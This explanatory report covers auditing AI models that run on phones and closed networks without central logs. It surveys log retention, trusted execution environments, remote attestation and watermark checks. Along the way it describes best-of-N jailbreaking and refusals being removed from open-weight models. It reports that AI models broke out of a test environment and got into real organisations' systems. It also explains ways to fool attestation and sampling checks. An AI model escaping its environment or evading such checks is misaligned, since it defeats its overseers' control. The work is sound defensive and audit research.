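# Auditing AI on devices and closed networks without central logs

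## What is lost when AI runs without central logs

An artificial intelligence (AI) model is a file of numbers, called weights, that its developer produces by training. A computer uses the weights to turn a question into an answer, a step that engineers call inference. With most chatbots, inference happens on servers that the developer or a cloud company runs, and the question and answer travel over the internet. But a trained model can also run on the user's own phone or laptop, on a computer inside a machine, or on a network that its owner has cut off from the internet. This is called on-device inference, and it keeps private data on the device or closed network and works without an internet connection.

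It also removes the central log, a lasting record of prompts, outputs and events kept on a server outside the device. AI auditors, who check claims about a model or its use, rely heavily on such records. The extent of the loss is easiest to see by looking at systems that have them.

### The ordinary case

Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* describes how long the company, which makes Claude, keeps data from its strongest models. From 9 June 2026, Anthropic retained prompts and outputs for 30 days, even for business customers that had earlier arranged for it to keep nothing. If an automated system flags a conversation as a breach of the rules, Anthropic can keep the text for up to two years and the safety scores for up to seven.

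Central logs hold so much because some attacks are visible only across many requests. In best-of-N jailbreaking, an attacker sends hundreds of slightly different versions of a forbidden request, hoping that one gets through. Any one of them may look like an oddly worded question, but the attack is unmistakable when they are viewed together.

Once something looks wrong, investigators go back through the record. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence* page lists the steps: detect the activity, work out what the actor was doing, identify the actor where the evidence allows, ban the accounts, then improve the safeguards and share the findings. These findings can be very detailed. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a Russian-speaking espionage group whose AI agents checked whether security products had spotted the group's malware and rebuilt it until it went undetected.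 Anthropic counted more than 20 targeted organisations and could tell that the group had spent several days taking apart a drone's vision system, whereas each victim could have seen at most its own breach.

Prompts can also reveal intent, which finished products often hide. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) describes an investigation that began with AI-generated social media posts and led to a sham research institute. The operators had told ChatGPT to remove any linguistic clue that they were Russian, an instruction that readers of the posts would not have seen.

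A stored record also lets people ask questions that nobody had thought of at the time. When OpenAI disclosed in July 2026 that its models had broken out of a test environment, Anthropic searched 141,006 stored runs of its own security tests for anything similar. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that, within a day of starting the search, Anthropic found three incidents in which a model had got into the systems of real organisations, the earliest dating from April. The two organisations that Anthropic managed to reach had not noticed the intrusions. The search covered test transcripts, not customers' conversations, but customer logs can be searched in the same way.

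### Without the log

OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes an operation whose AI use the company could see only in part. A user with links to Chinese law enforcement asked ChatGPT to help plan a covert campaign against the Japanese prime minister, and the model refused. The same user also had ChatGPT edit status reports, which suggested that the campaign had gone ahead anyway as part of a larger effort that used AI models on the group's own machines. CyberScoop, a computer security news site, names the Chinese model DeepSeek as one of them. OpenAI learned of these local models only through the user's ChatGPT sessions and had no record of what the models had written.

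Some cloud services also run partly without central logs. OpenAI promises eligible business customers that it keeps neither prompts nor responses after processing a request (*Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models*, 2026). Its safety systems for these customers judged each interaction separately. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* explains that a system that checks each exchange and immediately discards it will miss the most sophisticated misuse, which is spread over many sessions and accounts.

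Both companies responded by arranging not to hold the record themselves. Anthropic announced a system that keeps the log in the customer's own cloud storage, scans a rolling window of it automatically, and sends alerts to the customer's staff. OpenAI previewed a system that scans related interactions and sends the company only the category and severity of an alert. CX Today's *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* reports that Anthropic's change came less than three months after the 30-day rule, following complaints from businesses. Who holds the log is evidently negotiable, but in all these arrangements the model still runs on a server that the provider or its cloud partner operates, and somebody still has a log.

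A phone may keep no logs of AI use at all. According to Google, AICore, the part of Android that runs the small Gemini Nano model for apps, isolates each request and stores no record of the input or output. An app may keep its own copy, as a voice recorder does when it saves a summary it requested, but outsiders cannot rely on this. Software on the phone can still check each request as it arrives. Without stored records, however, an investigator who learns in July of a trick people began using in April cannot search earlier requests for it, and a provider cannot compare an odd request on one phone with a thousand others.

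### How much AI runs this way

McCullough (2026), writing for Google in *Gemma 4*, reported that Gemini Nano was available on more than 140 million devices by April 2026. That figure counts the devices that can run the model and doesn't measure how often people use it. The next generation of Gemini Nano builds on Gemma 4, which Google also gives away for anyone to run. In August, *The Pixel 11 series* (Boone and Rathi, 2026) announced phones that run the latest Gemini Nano on the device.

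Apple introduced two on-device models in June 2026, one with 3 billion weights and one with 20 billion. The larger model is too big for a phone's working memory, so the device keeps it in flash storage and loads only the parts that suit each request, between 1 and 4 billion weights at a time. The larger model runs only on Apple's most capable chips.

Models like these summarise recordings, suggest replies and warn of scam messages, and the harm they could do is modest. Open-weight models, whose developers publish the weights for anyone to download, run and modify, are more worrying. The strongest are far too big for a phone, but an organisation with its own servers can run them in private. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, published *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, which examines how far these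 models trail closed ones at hacking.

AISI gave the models 70 short security exercises, with five attempts at each, and had them attack simulated company networks. GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from June 2026, did about as well on the exercises as the best closed models from four months earlier. One of the simulated networks takes 32 steps to take over, which AISI thinks would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far on that network as a closed model almost seven months older. AISI therefore estimates that open models are 4 to 7 months behind closed ones, down from 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. It considers the network result weaker evidence because it ran fewer tests of that kind. It also warns that the estimate does not predict whether open models will repeat the large jump that closed models made in April 2026.

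For an auditor, the effect on safeguards matters more than the size of the gap. Monitoring, filters and bans all depend on control over access, which a developer permanently gives up by publishing the weights. Training a model to refuse harmful requests changes the weights themselves, but anyone who has them can often undo that training easily. AISI's testers needed little effort to deal with refusals. When DeepSeek V4-Pro, the other open-weight model in the test, occasionally refused a task, they asked again.

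### Four questions for an auditor

Faced with a model on somebody else's hardware, an auditor has four things to find out:

1. Which model ran?
2. Were its safeguards in place?
3. How does it behave in the field?
4. What was it used for?

A cloud provider can say which model ran because its own staff put it on the server. On a phone, the installed model can change within a week. Google's *About Android AICore* explains that when Android updates the model, the device keeps both the old and new versions for up to three days so that it can switch back if the new one fails. Someone who checks the phone on Friday to find out which version wrote Tuesday's message may find both versions, or only the one that did not write it.

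The main safeguards here are guardrails, which are filters that block or flag disallowed inputs and outputs. Users can't reach these filters on a server, but on a device the filters run on hardware that the provider doesn't control. If the filter were switched off, the right model would still pass any check that looked only at the model.

Auditors need to examine behaviour in the field separately because a laboratory test covers one version of a model under conditions the tester chose. Real users write in other languages, paste in longer documents and find uses that nobody planned for. A provider with logs can sample them to see how the model handles these cases. Without logs, the developer may know less than its users about how the model behaves in daily use.

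Use is the hardest of the four to audit, because inspecting a model doesn't show how it was used. An unaltered model with every filter running can write a letter to a landlord or the opening message of a fraud, and neither task changes the model file.

### Fingerprints, signatures and evidence

Most methods for answering these questions draw on a few tools from computer security. Phones complicate the task because they have little memory, so developers shrink models before shipping them, largely by quantisation, which stores each weight with fewer binary digits (bits). Three billion weights take up 6 gigabytes at 16 bits each and 1.5 gigabytes at 4 bits. Apple prepares its models for the loss of precision during training, but rounding can still change some answers, so tests of the full-size original do not automatically hold for the copy on the phone.

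A hash is a short fingerprint that a standard formula computes from a file. The same file always gives the same hash, and changing a single weight gives a completely different one. An auditor who knows the approved model's hash can therefore check a copy without comparing billions of numbers. However, the check shows only whether the two files match, so it can't distinguish harmless recompression from deliberate sabotage.

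A digital signature ties a hash to a signer, who holds a secret key and publishes a matching public key. Anyone with the public key can confirm that the owner of the secret key signed exactly this hash. The signature doesn't prove that the signed statement is true, so a line that reads "filter on" could have been signed while the filter was off.

A log is a system's record of its own activity, usually kept for the people who run it. Whoever controls the machine can often edit the log, so it is not yet audit evidence, which has to convince someone who does not trust the record-keeper. Tallam (2026), in *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents*, makes this distinction for AI agents inside companies and calls for records that are structured, complete and tamper-evident, meaning that any later change shows. Completeness is probably the hardest of these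 to achieve on a device that someone else controls, because cryptography can expose an altered entry but not one that was never written.

Two hardware techniques partly make up for the lack of central logs. A trusted execution environment (TEE) is a part of a processor that shields code and data from the operating system and the rest of the device. In remote attestation, hardware signs a statement about the software it has loaded, and someone elsewhere can check that statement.

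### Who might be lying

How much any of this proves depends on who is involved. The developer made or supplied the model. The device holder physically controls the phone, machine or network on which it runs. The auditor may be a regulator, a researcher, a treaty partner or the developer itself. The developer and whoever holds the machine are usually the same firm or business partners in the cloud, but they often don't know each other when the model runs on a device.

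Auditing is easiest when the device's holder has nothing to hide and nobody has tampered with anything. The auditor then only has to check for accidents, such as a failed update, and a version number in the settings menu or an ordinary local log is usually enough for that.

If a third party has broken into the device, for example with malware that swaps the model or disables the filter, the holder and auditor still want the same thing. But they can no longer trust the device's software, because malware can also display the correct version number. They need evidence from separate hardware in the device that the intruder cannot reach.

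A holder who tries to deceive the auditor is even harder to audit. Such a holder decides what the device connects to and when, and has the time and physical access to attack the chip itself. Often the holder doesn't need to attack it, because even the strongest evidence from the inspected device covers only that device. The holder can present a clean device for inspection and do the forbidden work on another machine with a downloaded open-weight model.

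### When there is no trace

Even if the holder is honest, nobody can reconstruct an event that left no trace. Traces sometimes survive away from the device, in published posts or another company's records. Both of OpenAI's investigations depended on such traces, but an auditor cannot count on finding them.

One remedy is to create evidence as the model runs, for instance by having the device sign a short record of each run. Someone has to set this up in advance, and it provides no records of earlier runs.

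An auditor can test the model again because its weights do not degrade. A copy with the same hash, run under the same settings, is the model that ran in the spring. The auditor can put new questions to it and learn what it tends to do, but these tests cannot show what the holder asked it then.

Where neither works, the remaining option is to prevent misuse, for example with a filter that stops dangerous requests or a device that refuses to load an altered model. Successful blocking leaves less to investigate afterwards, but the auditor still needs evidence that the block was switched on.

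## Running a model in a protected area of the device

On an ordinary phone, whoever controls the operating system can read and change anything in memory, including the weights of a running model and the filter that checks its answers. A trusted execution environment (TEE) puts part of that memory out of the operating system's reach. Most phones use processor designs from the company Arm, and there are three main ways to build a TEE on them.

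### Dividing the device

TrustZone, which Arm introduced in 2004, gives the processor two modes. The normal world runs Android or another full operating system, together with the user's apps. The secure world runs a much smaller operating system and a few trusted programs, for jobs such as managing encryption keys. *TZ-LLM* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) explains that a hardware filter reserves up to eight continuous blocks of memory for the secure world and stops the normal world from reading them.

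The barrier protects only the secure world, which can read all of the normal world's memory. A flaw in the secure operating system can therefore endanger the whole phone, and attackers have found many such flaws. Manufacturers respond by keeping the secure world small and restricting who may install programs there. Siby, Abdollahi and colleagues (2024) point out in *GuaranTEE* that TrustZone suits a manufacturer's own services better than software from outside developers.

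Another way is to use a hypervisor, a program that runs beneath the operating system and lets several systems share one machine, each in its own virtual machine. Android's protected KVM (pKVM) assigns each page of memory, a small fixed-size block, to a single owner. The normal operating system can't read a page that belongs to a protected virtual machine. It can reclaim the page, but the hypervisor wipes it first. Developers can run ordinary Linux software inside the protected machine, which is much easier than rewriting it for the secure world. However, Moon, Kim and colleagues note in *ASGARD* that on current chips TrustZone's secure world can still read everything, including the hypervisor.

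Arm's newer Confidential Compute Architecture (CCA) closes that gap in hardware. It runs protected virtual machines, called realms, in a world separate from both the normal and the secure world. A fourth world, called root, holds the small program that switches between the others. *Confidential Computing on Arm* (Mordaunt, 2026) explains that a table lists the world each memory page belongs to, and that the hardware checks this table at every memory access. Only the root world can change the table. A realm receives its input by reading normal memory, but neither the normal nor the secure world can read a realm's memory.

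The normal operating system still creates the realms, supplies their memory and decides when they run. A device holder can therefore deny a realm memory or running time, or shut it down, but can't read its contents.

Phones with realms may not be available for some time. In a 2024 talk, Siby and colleagues projected that they would be deployed in 2028. Wang and colleagues wrote in *TZ-LLM* (2026) that mobile devices still lacked hardware for this kind of confidential virtual machine.

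### One answer, step by step

Wang and colleagues built TZ-LLM to run a language model inside TrustZone. A single question passes through it as follows:

1. The weights sit in the phone's storage as an encrypted file. Only the secure operating system can unlock the key to that file. The normal operating system can copy or delete the file but can't read the weights.
2. The user types a question into an ordinary app, which passes it to a program in the secure world. The normal operating system can read the question on the way.
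3. The normal operating system clears a block of memory and copies the encrypted weights into it. The secure world then closes the block to the normal world and decrypts the weights inside. The normal operating system has handled only scrambled data, though the amounts of memory involved reveal the size of each part of the model.
4. The processor computes the answer with the help of a neural processing unit (NPU), a chip for AI arithmetic. The normal operating system can't read the weights or the intermediate results. It does schedule the work, so it can time each job on the NPU. The timings may reveal how the model is built, but not the values of its weights.
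5. The answer goes back to the app, where the normal operating system can read it. The secure world wipes the memory it no longer needs and hands it back.

The weights stay hidden, but the normal operating system can read and alter the conversation. Siby and colleagues warn of the same weakness in realms, which take their inputs from normal memory and write their outputs back there. The normal operating system can therefore replace the user's question before it reaches the model, or the model's answer before it reaches the user. The TEE does not protect a guardrail that runs in the normal world.

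### Why large models fit badly

Phone makers designed the secure world for small programs and typically give it only 10 to 32 megabytes of memory, according to Moon and colleagues. Llama-3-8B, an open-weight model with 8 billion weights, takes up about 8 gigabytes even at 8 bits per weight. Phones have at most 24 gigabytes, so reserving enough for this model would make a third of the memory permanently unavailable to other programs, even on the best-equipped phone.

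The alternative is to borrow memory whenever the user asks a question. But TrustZone's filter protects only continuous blocks, and the free memory of a phone in use is scattered in small pieces, so the operating system first has to move other programs' data out of the way. On Wang and colleagues' test board, clearing enough space for Llama-3-8B took up to 4.2 seconds. Reading the weights from storage took 4.1 seconds, decrypting them 0.9 and starting up the software 2.3. With some smaller delays, the user would wait an extra 11.6 seconds for the first word.

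Accelerators, such as NPUs and graphics processors (GPUs), are the other difficulty. The driver, the software that operates the accelerator, is usually part of the normal operating system, outside the protected area. A model can run on the main processor instead, but this is slow. Llama-3-8B took 164 seconds to process a prompt of 512 tokens (words or pieces of words). The NPU made this step 12.5 times faster.

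Lending the NPU to the secure world is risky because the NPU can read memory directly, without going through the processor. If the normal world kept control of the NPU while the NPU had access to the weights, an attacker could use it to copy them out. Moving the whole NPU driver into the secure world would prevent this but would add an estimated 60,000 lines of code to an area that is supposed to stay small.

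Some earlier designs avoided both problems by protecting only part of the model and running the rest on an accelerator in the normal world. *An Early Experience with Confidential Computing Architecture for On-Device Model Protection* (Abdollahi, Maheri and colleagues, 2025) cites research showing that the exposed part can leak private information about the training data, especially when an attacker combines it with public models. An auditor would also object that the device holder can change the layers left outside unless something else checks them.

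### Bringing the accelerator inside

TZ-LLM protects the whole model and still uses the NPU. A language model works through its layers in a fixed order, so the system can fetch and decrypt the next layer while the chips compute the current one. Much of the loading therefore adds no delay. Afterwards the system releases the memory in reverse order, which keeps the remaining block in one piece and the first layers ready for the next question.

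Wang and colleagues also split the NPU's driver. Most of it stays in the normal world and manages the job queue and the power supply. About 1,000 lines of code go into the secure world, just enough to launch a job and collect the result. When the model needs the NPU, the secure driver puts an empty placeholder job in the normal queue. When the placeholder's turn comes, the secure driver blocks the normal world from the NPU's controls, waits for any earlier job to finish, and only then gives the NPU access to the secure memory. If it opened the memory sooner, a leftover job from the normal world could read the weights.

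The test machine was an Orange Pi 5 Plus, a single-board computer with a Rockchip RK3588 processor and 16 gigabytes of memory. It ran four models, ranging from TinyLlama, with 1.1 billion weights, to Llama-3-8B. The protected models took 5.2% to 28.3% longer on average to produce the first token than unprotected models that also had to load from storage, and then generated text 1.3% to 4.9% more slowly. This comparison is reasonable for a phone that can't keep a large model loaded all day. Compared with an unprotected model already in memory, TZ-LLM had a much larger first-token overhead on short chats, of 2.5 to 3.7 times.

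TZ-LLM is also designed for models that need all their weights. It would be a poor match for Apple's larger on-device model, which loads only the parts that suit each request. TZ-LLM fetches all of such a model, including the parts that won't be used, and keeps it in memory while the model generates text.

Moon and colleagues used virtualisation. Their system, ASGARD, extends pKVM so that a protected virtual machine can temporarily take full control of the NPU. The manufacturer's driver runs unmodified inside the virtual machine. A filter between the NPU and memory limits the NPU to that machine's pages, and the hypervisor resets the NPU before anything else can use it, so that no weights remain in it.

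This approach puts a whole Linux system inside the protected area, and a flaw anywhere in that system could expose the model. Moon and colleagues therefore removed everything the model didn't need, including networking and debugging tools, which reduced the system to 17.4 megabytes.

Most of ASGARD's delay came from interruptions. When the NPU reaches an operation it can't perform, it signals the main processor to take over, and the signal has to pass through the normal operating system. Moon and colleagues rearranged the calculations to group these operations. For a small text generator, this cut the number of exits to the normal world from 38 to 20 and the slowdown from 33.9% to 3.3%. Across six models, the largest remaining slowdown was 6.1%. One image model ran 1.4% faster than its unprotected version.

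These figures are better than TZ-LLM's, but the task was much easier. ASGARD ran on a closely related chip, the RK3588S, with models that recognise images or process 16 tokens of text, and 512 megabytes of memory was enough for each virtual machine. It is still unclear how well ASGARD would run a chatbot with several billion weights.

### Realms in simulation

Siby and colleagues had no CCA chip to test in 2024, so they used Arm's simulator. They ran a 16-megabyte image-recognition model in a realm and in an ordinary virtual machine. Each image took 361.6 million processor instructions in the realm and 222.2 million outside it, about 1.6 times as many. Creating the realm took almost 27 times as many instructions as creating an ordinary virtual machine, but a realm can handle many requests once it is running.

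A year later, largely the same group reduced the overhead to 17–22% for eight models, the largest of which was TinyLlama. The model from the 2024 test now needed 21% more instructions. Better counting probably explains part of the improvement. The earlier experiment estimated the model's share by subtracting the simulator's background activity from a total, whereas Abdollahi and colleagues traced the instructions individually. Both experiments counted instructions because the simulator can't reproduce the timing of a real chip, so neither reliably predicts how much slower a phone would be.

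Neither experiment used an accelerator. An extension to CCA will let a realm check a GPU's credentials and then take exclusive control of it, but Mordaunt reported in July 2026 that developers were still adding support for this to Linux. Accelerators may also become less important. Android Authority's *Is the AI chip dead?* (2026) reports that Arm wants the main processor to do more of the AI work in the leading phones of 2027. A model that runs well on the main processor could run in a realm without an accelerator.

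### Hidden from the auditor too

These systems are meant to keep the device holder from getting the developer's weights. Wang and colleagues considered a curious user, or a malicious app, trying to steal a model that may have cost millions of dollars to develop. An auditor examining the phone has the same access as that user.

Without a TEE, the auditor can often extract the model. Siby and colleagues cite a study of Android apps in which 41% had no protection for their models, and simple attacks could overcome the encryption that others used. With the weights, an auditor can compare their hash with that of the approved version and study how the model works internally. If the weights are in a TEE, the auditor can do neither without the developer's help and can only query the model. ASGARD returns the label that the model chose but not the model's confidence in it, which would have shown the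 auditor how close the decision was.

Abdollahi and colleagues tried to work out whether particular images had been in the training data of two image classifiers, with and without access to the weights. Their success rate was on average 8.3 percentage points higher with the weights than with the answers alone. They count this difference as a gain in privacy, which it is for people whose pictures are in the training data. But an auditor who suspects a developer of training on pictures without permission would run much the same test, and the TEE would weaken it by hiding the weights.

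GuaranTEE could accommodate an auditor more easily, because Siby and colleagues also wanted developers to be able to confirm that their genuine model was running. The software for the realm comes from a third party that both the developer and the device holder trust. An auditor could take that role and inspect the software before anyone installs it, but outsiders would still need proof that the phone had loaded that software.

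A TEE by itself keeps no record of use. TZ-LLM clears its working memory after each answer, and the question and answer survive only if an app saves them in the normal world. A developer could program a realm to count answers, which Siby and colleagues suggest as a way to enforce a limit on how many a customer may get. An auditor could learn from the count how often the protected model had run, but not what anyone had asked it. The count would also exclude any other model that the holder runs in the normal world, where TZ-LLM is designed to let programs keep using the same NPU.

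## Remote attestation of the model and its software

A trusted execution environment (TEE) protects an altered model just as well as an approved one, and an outsider can't see which one it contains. Remote attestation lets the outsider find out by having the device's hardware sign a statement about the loaded software.

*RFC 9334* (Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, 2023) supplies the usual names for the participants. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops the internet's technical standards, published it as a general guide and left the details of each protocol to others. One of its examples is a manufacturer that wants to hide its machine learning model from its own customers. A customer's device has to attest its software before the manufacturer releases the model or the key that decrypts it. An auditor can use the same procedure to find out what a device is running. Five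 of the roles matter here:

- The Attester is the device that produces the evidence, such as a phone.
- The Verifier checks the evidence.
- The Relying Party acts on the result, for example by approving the phone for use in a hospital.
- The Endorser, usually the chip maker, vouches for the hardware and its signing key.
- The Reference Value Provider supplies the approved hashes. For an AI model, this would normally be the developer.

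One organisation can fill several roles. In the examples below, the auditor is both Verifier and Relying Party.

### One challenge and one answer

A basic attestation goes as follows:

1. The auditor sends the device a fresh random number, called a nonce. Nobody could have prepared an answer to it in advance.
2. The device measures its software in layers, starting when it is switched on. Code that is built into the chip hashes the bootloader, the small program that starts the operating system. The bootloader then hashes the core of the operating system before starting it. The chain can continue up to the AI software, which hashes the weights as it loads them.
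3. A secret key in the hardware signs the measurements together with the nonce. The software under examination can't read this key.
4. The auditor checks the signature with the matching public key, and checks the chip maker's certificate, which confirms that the key belongs to a genuine chip.
5. The auditor checks that the nonce is the right one and compares the measurements with the approved values.

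Suppose a phone should be running version A of a model, whose approved hash begins with 7c41, but an update has installed version B, whose hash begins with e09b. The auditor sends the nonce 583920, although a real one would be much longer. The phone hashes the weights it has loaded, gets e09b, and signs that value along with the nonce. The signature is valid and the nonce is correct, so the answer comes from a genuine chip and is new. But the phone fails the audit because e09b doesn't match the approved hash.

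A holder who wants to hide version B can't change e09b to 7c41, because that would invalidate the signature. An old answer from when the phone ran version A would contain the wrong nonce, and an answer signed with a home-made key would lack the chip maker's certificate. The holder might also leave version A in storage for the phone to hash, while running version B from somewhere else. To prevent this, the measuring software has to hash the copy it loads into protected memory.

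A holder who forwards the nonce to a second phone that does run version A is harder to catch, because the second phone's answer passes every check described so far. Birkholz and colleagues warn that a Verifier must not accept evidence from a different, more trustworthy environment. A maker's certificate alone can't rule out this substitution, because every healthy device of the same make has one. The auditor therefore needs to know the public key of the phone being audited.

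That reduces privacy somewhat, since anyone who sees several reports can recognise the phone by its key. In anonymous schemes, a device proves only that it belongs to a large group. These schemes would suit a survey of many phones, but they would also let the second phone submit a report in place of the first.

The auditor can approve more than one hash, for example to accept both the old and new versions of a model during an Android update. Approved values have to reach the auditor in machine-readable form, and the IETF's *Remote ATtestation ProcedureS (rats) Internet Drafts* list a common format that was still a draft in early 2026. A match with an approved hash means little unless someone has tied that hash to published code and test results.

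### What to measure

An AI system's answers depend on more than its weights. Bicakci (2026), in *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model*, considers a public agency that uses a language model to help score grant applications. The agency has to keep its scoring rules secret so that applicants can't tailor their applications to the model, but a rejected applicant may want proof that the agency followed those rules. In Bicakci's design, the hardware measures the weights, the scoring rules, the prompt template, the program that runs the model and the security settings. If the agency used the right model with the wrong rules, the measurement wouldn't match the expected value.

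For a model on a phone or another device, the auditor should ask for measurements of at least these parts:

- The weights, in the compressed form that the device actually uses.
- Any adapters, which are small sets of extra weights that change a model's behaviour. The original file stays the same, so a hash of that file alone would miss them.
- The system prompt, the standing instructions that the developer places before the user's question. It often contains safety rules and, for an AI agent, determines which tools the model may use. Editing it takes seconds and no knowledge of machine learning.
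- The guardrail, with its settings. A filter that blocks nothing because someone has raised its threshold is still the same program.
- The runtime, the program that loads the weights, computes the answers and calls the guardrail. An altered runtime could skip an intact guardrail. It also includes the tokenizer, which converts text into the numbers that the model works with.

An agent's control program, language model and outside apps may come from companies that don't trust one another. *AgenTEE* (Abdollahi, Al Sadi and colleagues, 2026) puts them in separate realms, the protected virtual machines of Arm's CCA. Each realm starts from a public software image and sends its owner a signed measurement. If the owner accepts the measurement, it sends the secret material, such as the weights or the system prompt, over an encrypted connection. The realms also attest to one another before they exchange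 data.

This order suits the owners, but the first measurement covers only the public image because the weights arrive later. An auditor who sees only that measurement knows which loader is running but not which model it received. For an auditor to identify the model, the realm would also have to hash the weight files as they arrived and report those hashes.

The separation slowed the agents by less than 5.15% compared with running the same parts as ordinary programs. However, Abdollahi and colleagues could not buy a device with CCA in April 2026, so they measured this on a prototype that imitates CCA on a Radxa Rock 5B, a single-board computer. They describe the result as an approximation of future hardware.

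### Attesting a single answer

Measuring loaded software shows which model was ready to run. Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues (2026), in *PAL\*M*, also attest what a model did with a particular input. They call this property attestation. A property is a statement that connects an operation with its inputs and outputs. For a question *q*, a tokenizer *T*, a model *M* and an answer *r*, the property is:

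*r* = *M*(*T*(*q*))

The evidence contains the hashes of all four. In a conversation, it also contains a hash of the earlier questions and answers, because they influence the next answer. An auditor who later obtains the text can hash it and check that the hashes match. Until then, the evidence reveals neither the weights nor the conversation, although someone who guesses a short question could confirm the guess by hashing it.

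PAL\*M runs in a protected virtual machine on an Intel server processor, connected to an NVIDIA H100, a data-centre GPU that can attest its own configuration. The person requesting the attestation sends the operation, the inputs and a challenge. The host computer, which may be hostile, saves them to disk. The virtual machine reads them into its own memory, hashes them there, runs the model and hashes the output. It passes the hashes and the challenge to the processor, which adds a measurement of the virtual machine, and an Intel component signs the result. The requester can then show the signed evidence to any number of auditors, who need not have been present.

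Most of the time PAL\*M adds goes into hashing the model's weights. With Llama-3.1-8B, which took up 15 gigabytes in these tests, a single question took 14.5 seconds without PAL\*M and 43.3 seconds with it. Hashing accounted for 27.2 of the 28.8 extra seconds, and producing the signed evidence took less than a second. In a conversation of 50 questions, the system needed to hash the weights only once. The total rose from 227 to 256 seconds, so PAL\*M accounted for about 11% of the session's time. For two smaller models, Gemma-3-4B and Phi-4-Mini, it accounted for about 4% and 7%.

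At the same speed, hashing a phone model of 1.5 gigabytes would take about three seconds. A phone with a comparably fast processor could do this once, when it loads the model. The harder requirement is a protected virtual machine with an accelerator that can attest itself, which phones don't yet offer.

PAL\*M may be more useful for phones at an earlier stage, when the developer compresses the model. The system can compress the model inside the protected machine and sign the hashes of the original model, the compressed model and the settings. For Llama-3.1-8B, this took 813 seconds instead of 774. An auditor could then use the hash that a phone reports to trace its model to the full-size original.

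The same approach works for training data, with one complication. Large datasets don't fit into protected memory, so the software reads records from an ordinary disk, usually in random order, and an ordinary hash would change with the order. Chantasantitam and colleagues use a multiset hash, which converts each record into a large number and multiplies all the numbers together:

*H* = *h*(*d*₁, 1) × *h*(*d*₂, 2) × … × *h*(*d*ₙ, *n*)

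Here *d*₁ is the first record, *h* is the function that converts a record and its position into a number, and the multiplication uses remainders after division by a large prime so that the result stays a fixed size. The order of multiplication doesn't affect the product. Because each number depends on the record's position, an attacker who supplies a different record from the one requested changes the product.

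With this method, training GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, took 425 minutes instead of 401. The slowdown was much larger when each record needed little other work. Calculating simple statistics about the same collection of books took 577 minutes instead of 332.

Chantasantitam and colleagues checked the protocol with Tamarin, a program that searches for ways to break cryptographic protocols, and confirmed that the protocol's guarantees hold under their assumptions. Those guarantees cover only the runs that someone chooses to attest. A company could ask its model the same question twenty times and submit the best answer. Chantasantitam and colleagues suggest that auditors publish nonces that soon expire, or accept evidence only for whole conversations. Either measure makes it harder to pick out the best answers, but a company can still leave out a whole conversation.

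### A watermark that the device checks itself

*AttestLLM* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) uses hardware much closer to a phone's. The system leaves the model in normal memory, where it runs at full speed, and uses the TEE to check samples of the model.

Before shipping the device, the vendor hides a watermark in the model. A language model consists of layers, each of which takes a list of numbers from the previous layer and outputs another list, called its activations. The vendor adjusts the weights slightly so that, for certain secret inputs, each layer's activations encode a string of binary digits, about 20 per layer on average. Layers with the largest activations get fewer digits, since changes there are more likely to harm the model's answers.

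A timer in the TEE starts a check after every 100 tokens by default. The TEE picks a few layers at random, copies them into protected memory, feeds them the secret inputs and reads out the digits. If every digit is right, the model may continue; otherwise, the TEE resets the device. Between checks, a hypervisor watches for changes to the memory that holds the model.

Zhang and colleagues tested six models from the Llama 3, Qwen3 and Phi-4 families, with 1 to 15 billion weights, each compressed to 4 and to 8 bits per weight. Every watermarked layer passed and every layer without a watermark failed. The watermark lowered average accuracy on standard language tests by 0.09% for the 4-bit models and 0.15% for the 8-bit ones. On an Arm processor with 16 gigabytes of memory, the checks added 9.3% to the time per token at 4 bits and 8.3% at 8 bits, and about 7% to energy use.

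Zhang and colleagues compare this with designs that pass the whole model through the TEE piece by piece. Those designs took 473% to 626% longer than an unprotected model. But the later TZ-LLM also keeps the whole model in the TEE and slows text generation far less, so checking samples has a smaller advantage than in their comparison.

To simulate an attack, Zhang and colleagues retrained the 8-bit version of Llama3-8B on a collection of toxic conversations. When they changed all 32 layers, every layer failed the check. When they changed only four, those four failed, but the TEE has to pick at least one of them to notice. If a model has *L* layers, an attacker changes *t* of them and the TEE checks *k* at a time, the chance of escaping *r* checks is:

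*P* = [C(*L* − *t*, *k*) / C(*L*, *k*)]^*r*

C(*L*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* layers from *L*. If four of 32 layers are altered and each check covers four layers, the attacker escapes one check 57% of the time and all of ten checks, or about 1,000 tokens, 0.4% of the time. This is good protection against someone who wants to run an altered model all day, but weaker against someone who needs one short answer or can get the desired effect by changing a single layer. One altered layer would escape ten checks about 26% of the time.

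These odds also assume that the hypervisor's memory monitoring can't be fooled. Zhang and colleagues trust the operating system to report correctly which memory pages hold the model, but a device holder who controls the operating system could misreport them. The researchers' argument against forged watermarks also depends on keeping the secret inputs and the decoding key encrypted, and they didn't test it.

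AttestLLM protects the vendor's property. Zhang and colleagues consider a reseller who replaces the vendor's optimised model with one that might perform badly or behave unsafely and damage the vendor's reputation. The system would also stop a user from installing a safer model, and it would accept a dangerous one if the vendor had watermarked it. It sends no signed report to outsiders, so a regulator would have to trust the vendor's claim that the check exists and works. It also doesn't cover the system prompt or the guardrail.

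### After the software has loaded

Even a program with the right hash can run incorrectly. Programs jump from one piece of code to another, such as to one function if a password is correct and to a different one if it is wrong. An attacker who exploits a memory error can redirect a jump and make the program run its own instructions in an order its programmers never intended. The hash stays the same because the code doesn't change. In an AI app, such an attack could skip a guardrail that is still in place and send the model's answer straight to the screen.

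Control-flow attestation detects these attacks by recording the jumps. Protected software or special hardware writes the destination of each jump to a log that the program can't alter, then signs the log together with the program's hash. The auditor compares the log with a map of the program's legitimate paths.

A compromised device may refuse to send this log. The auditor will notice that the log is missing but won't learn why. *TRACES* (Caulfield, Joia Neto et al., 2024) addresses this problem for microcontrollers, the small single-chip computers in sensors and appliances. It uses a version of TrustZone for such chips, so it works on hardware already on sale.

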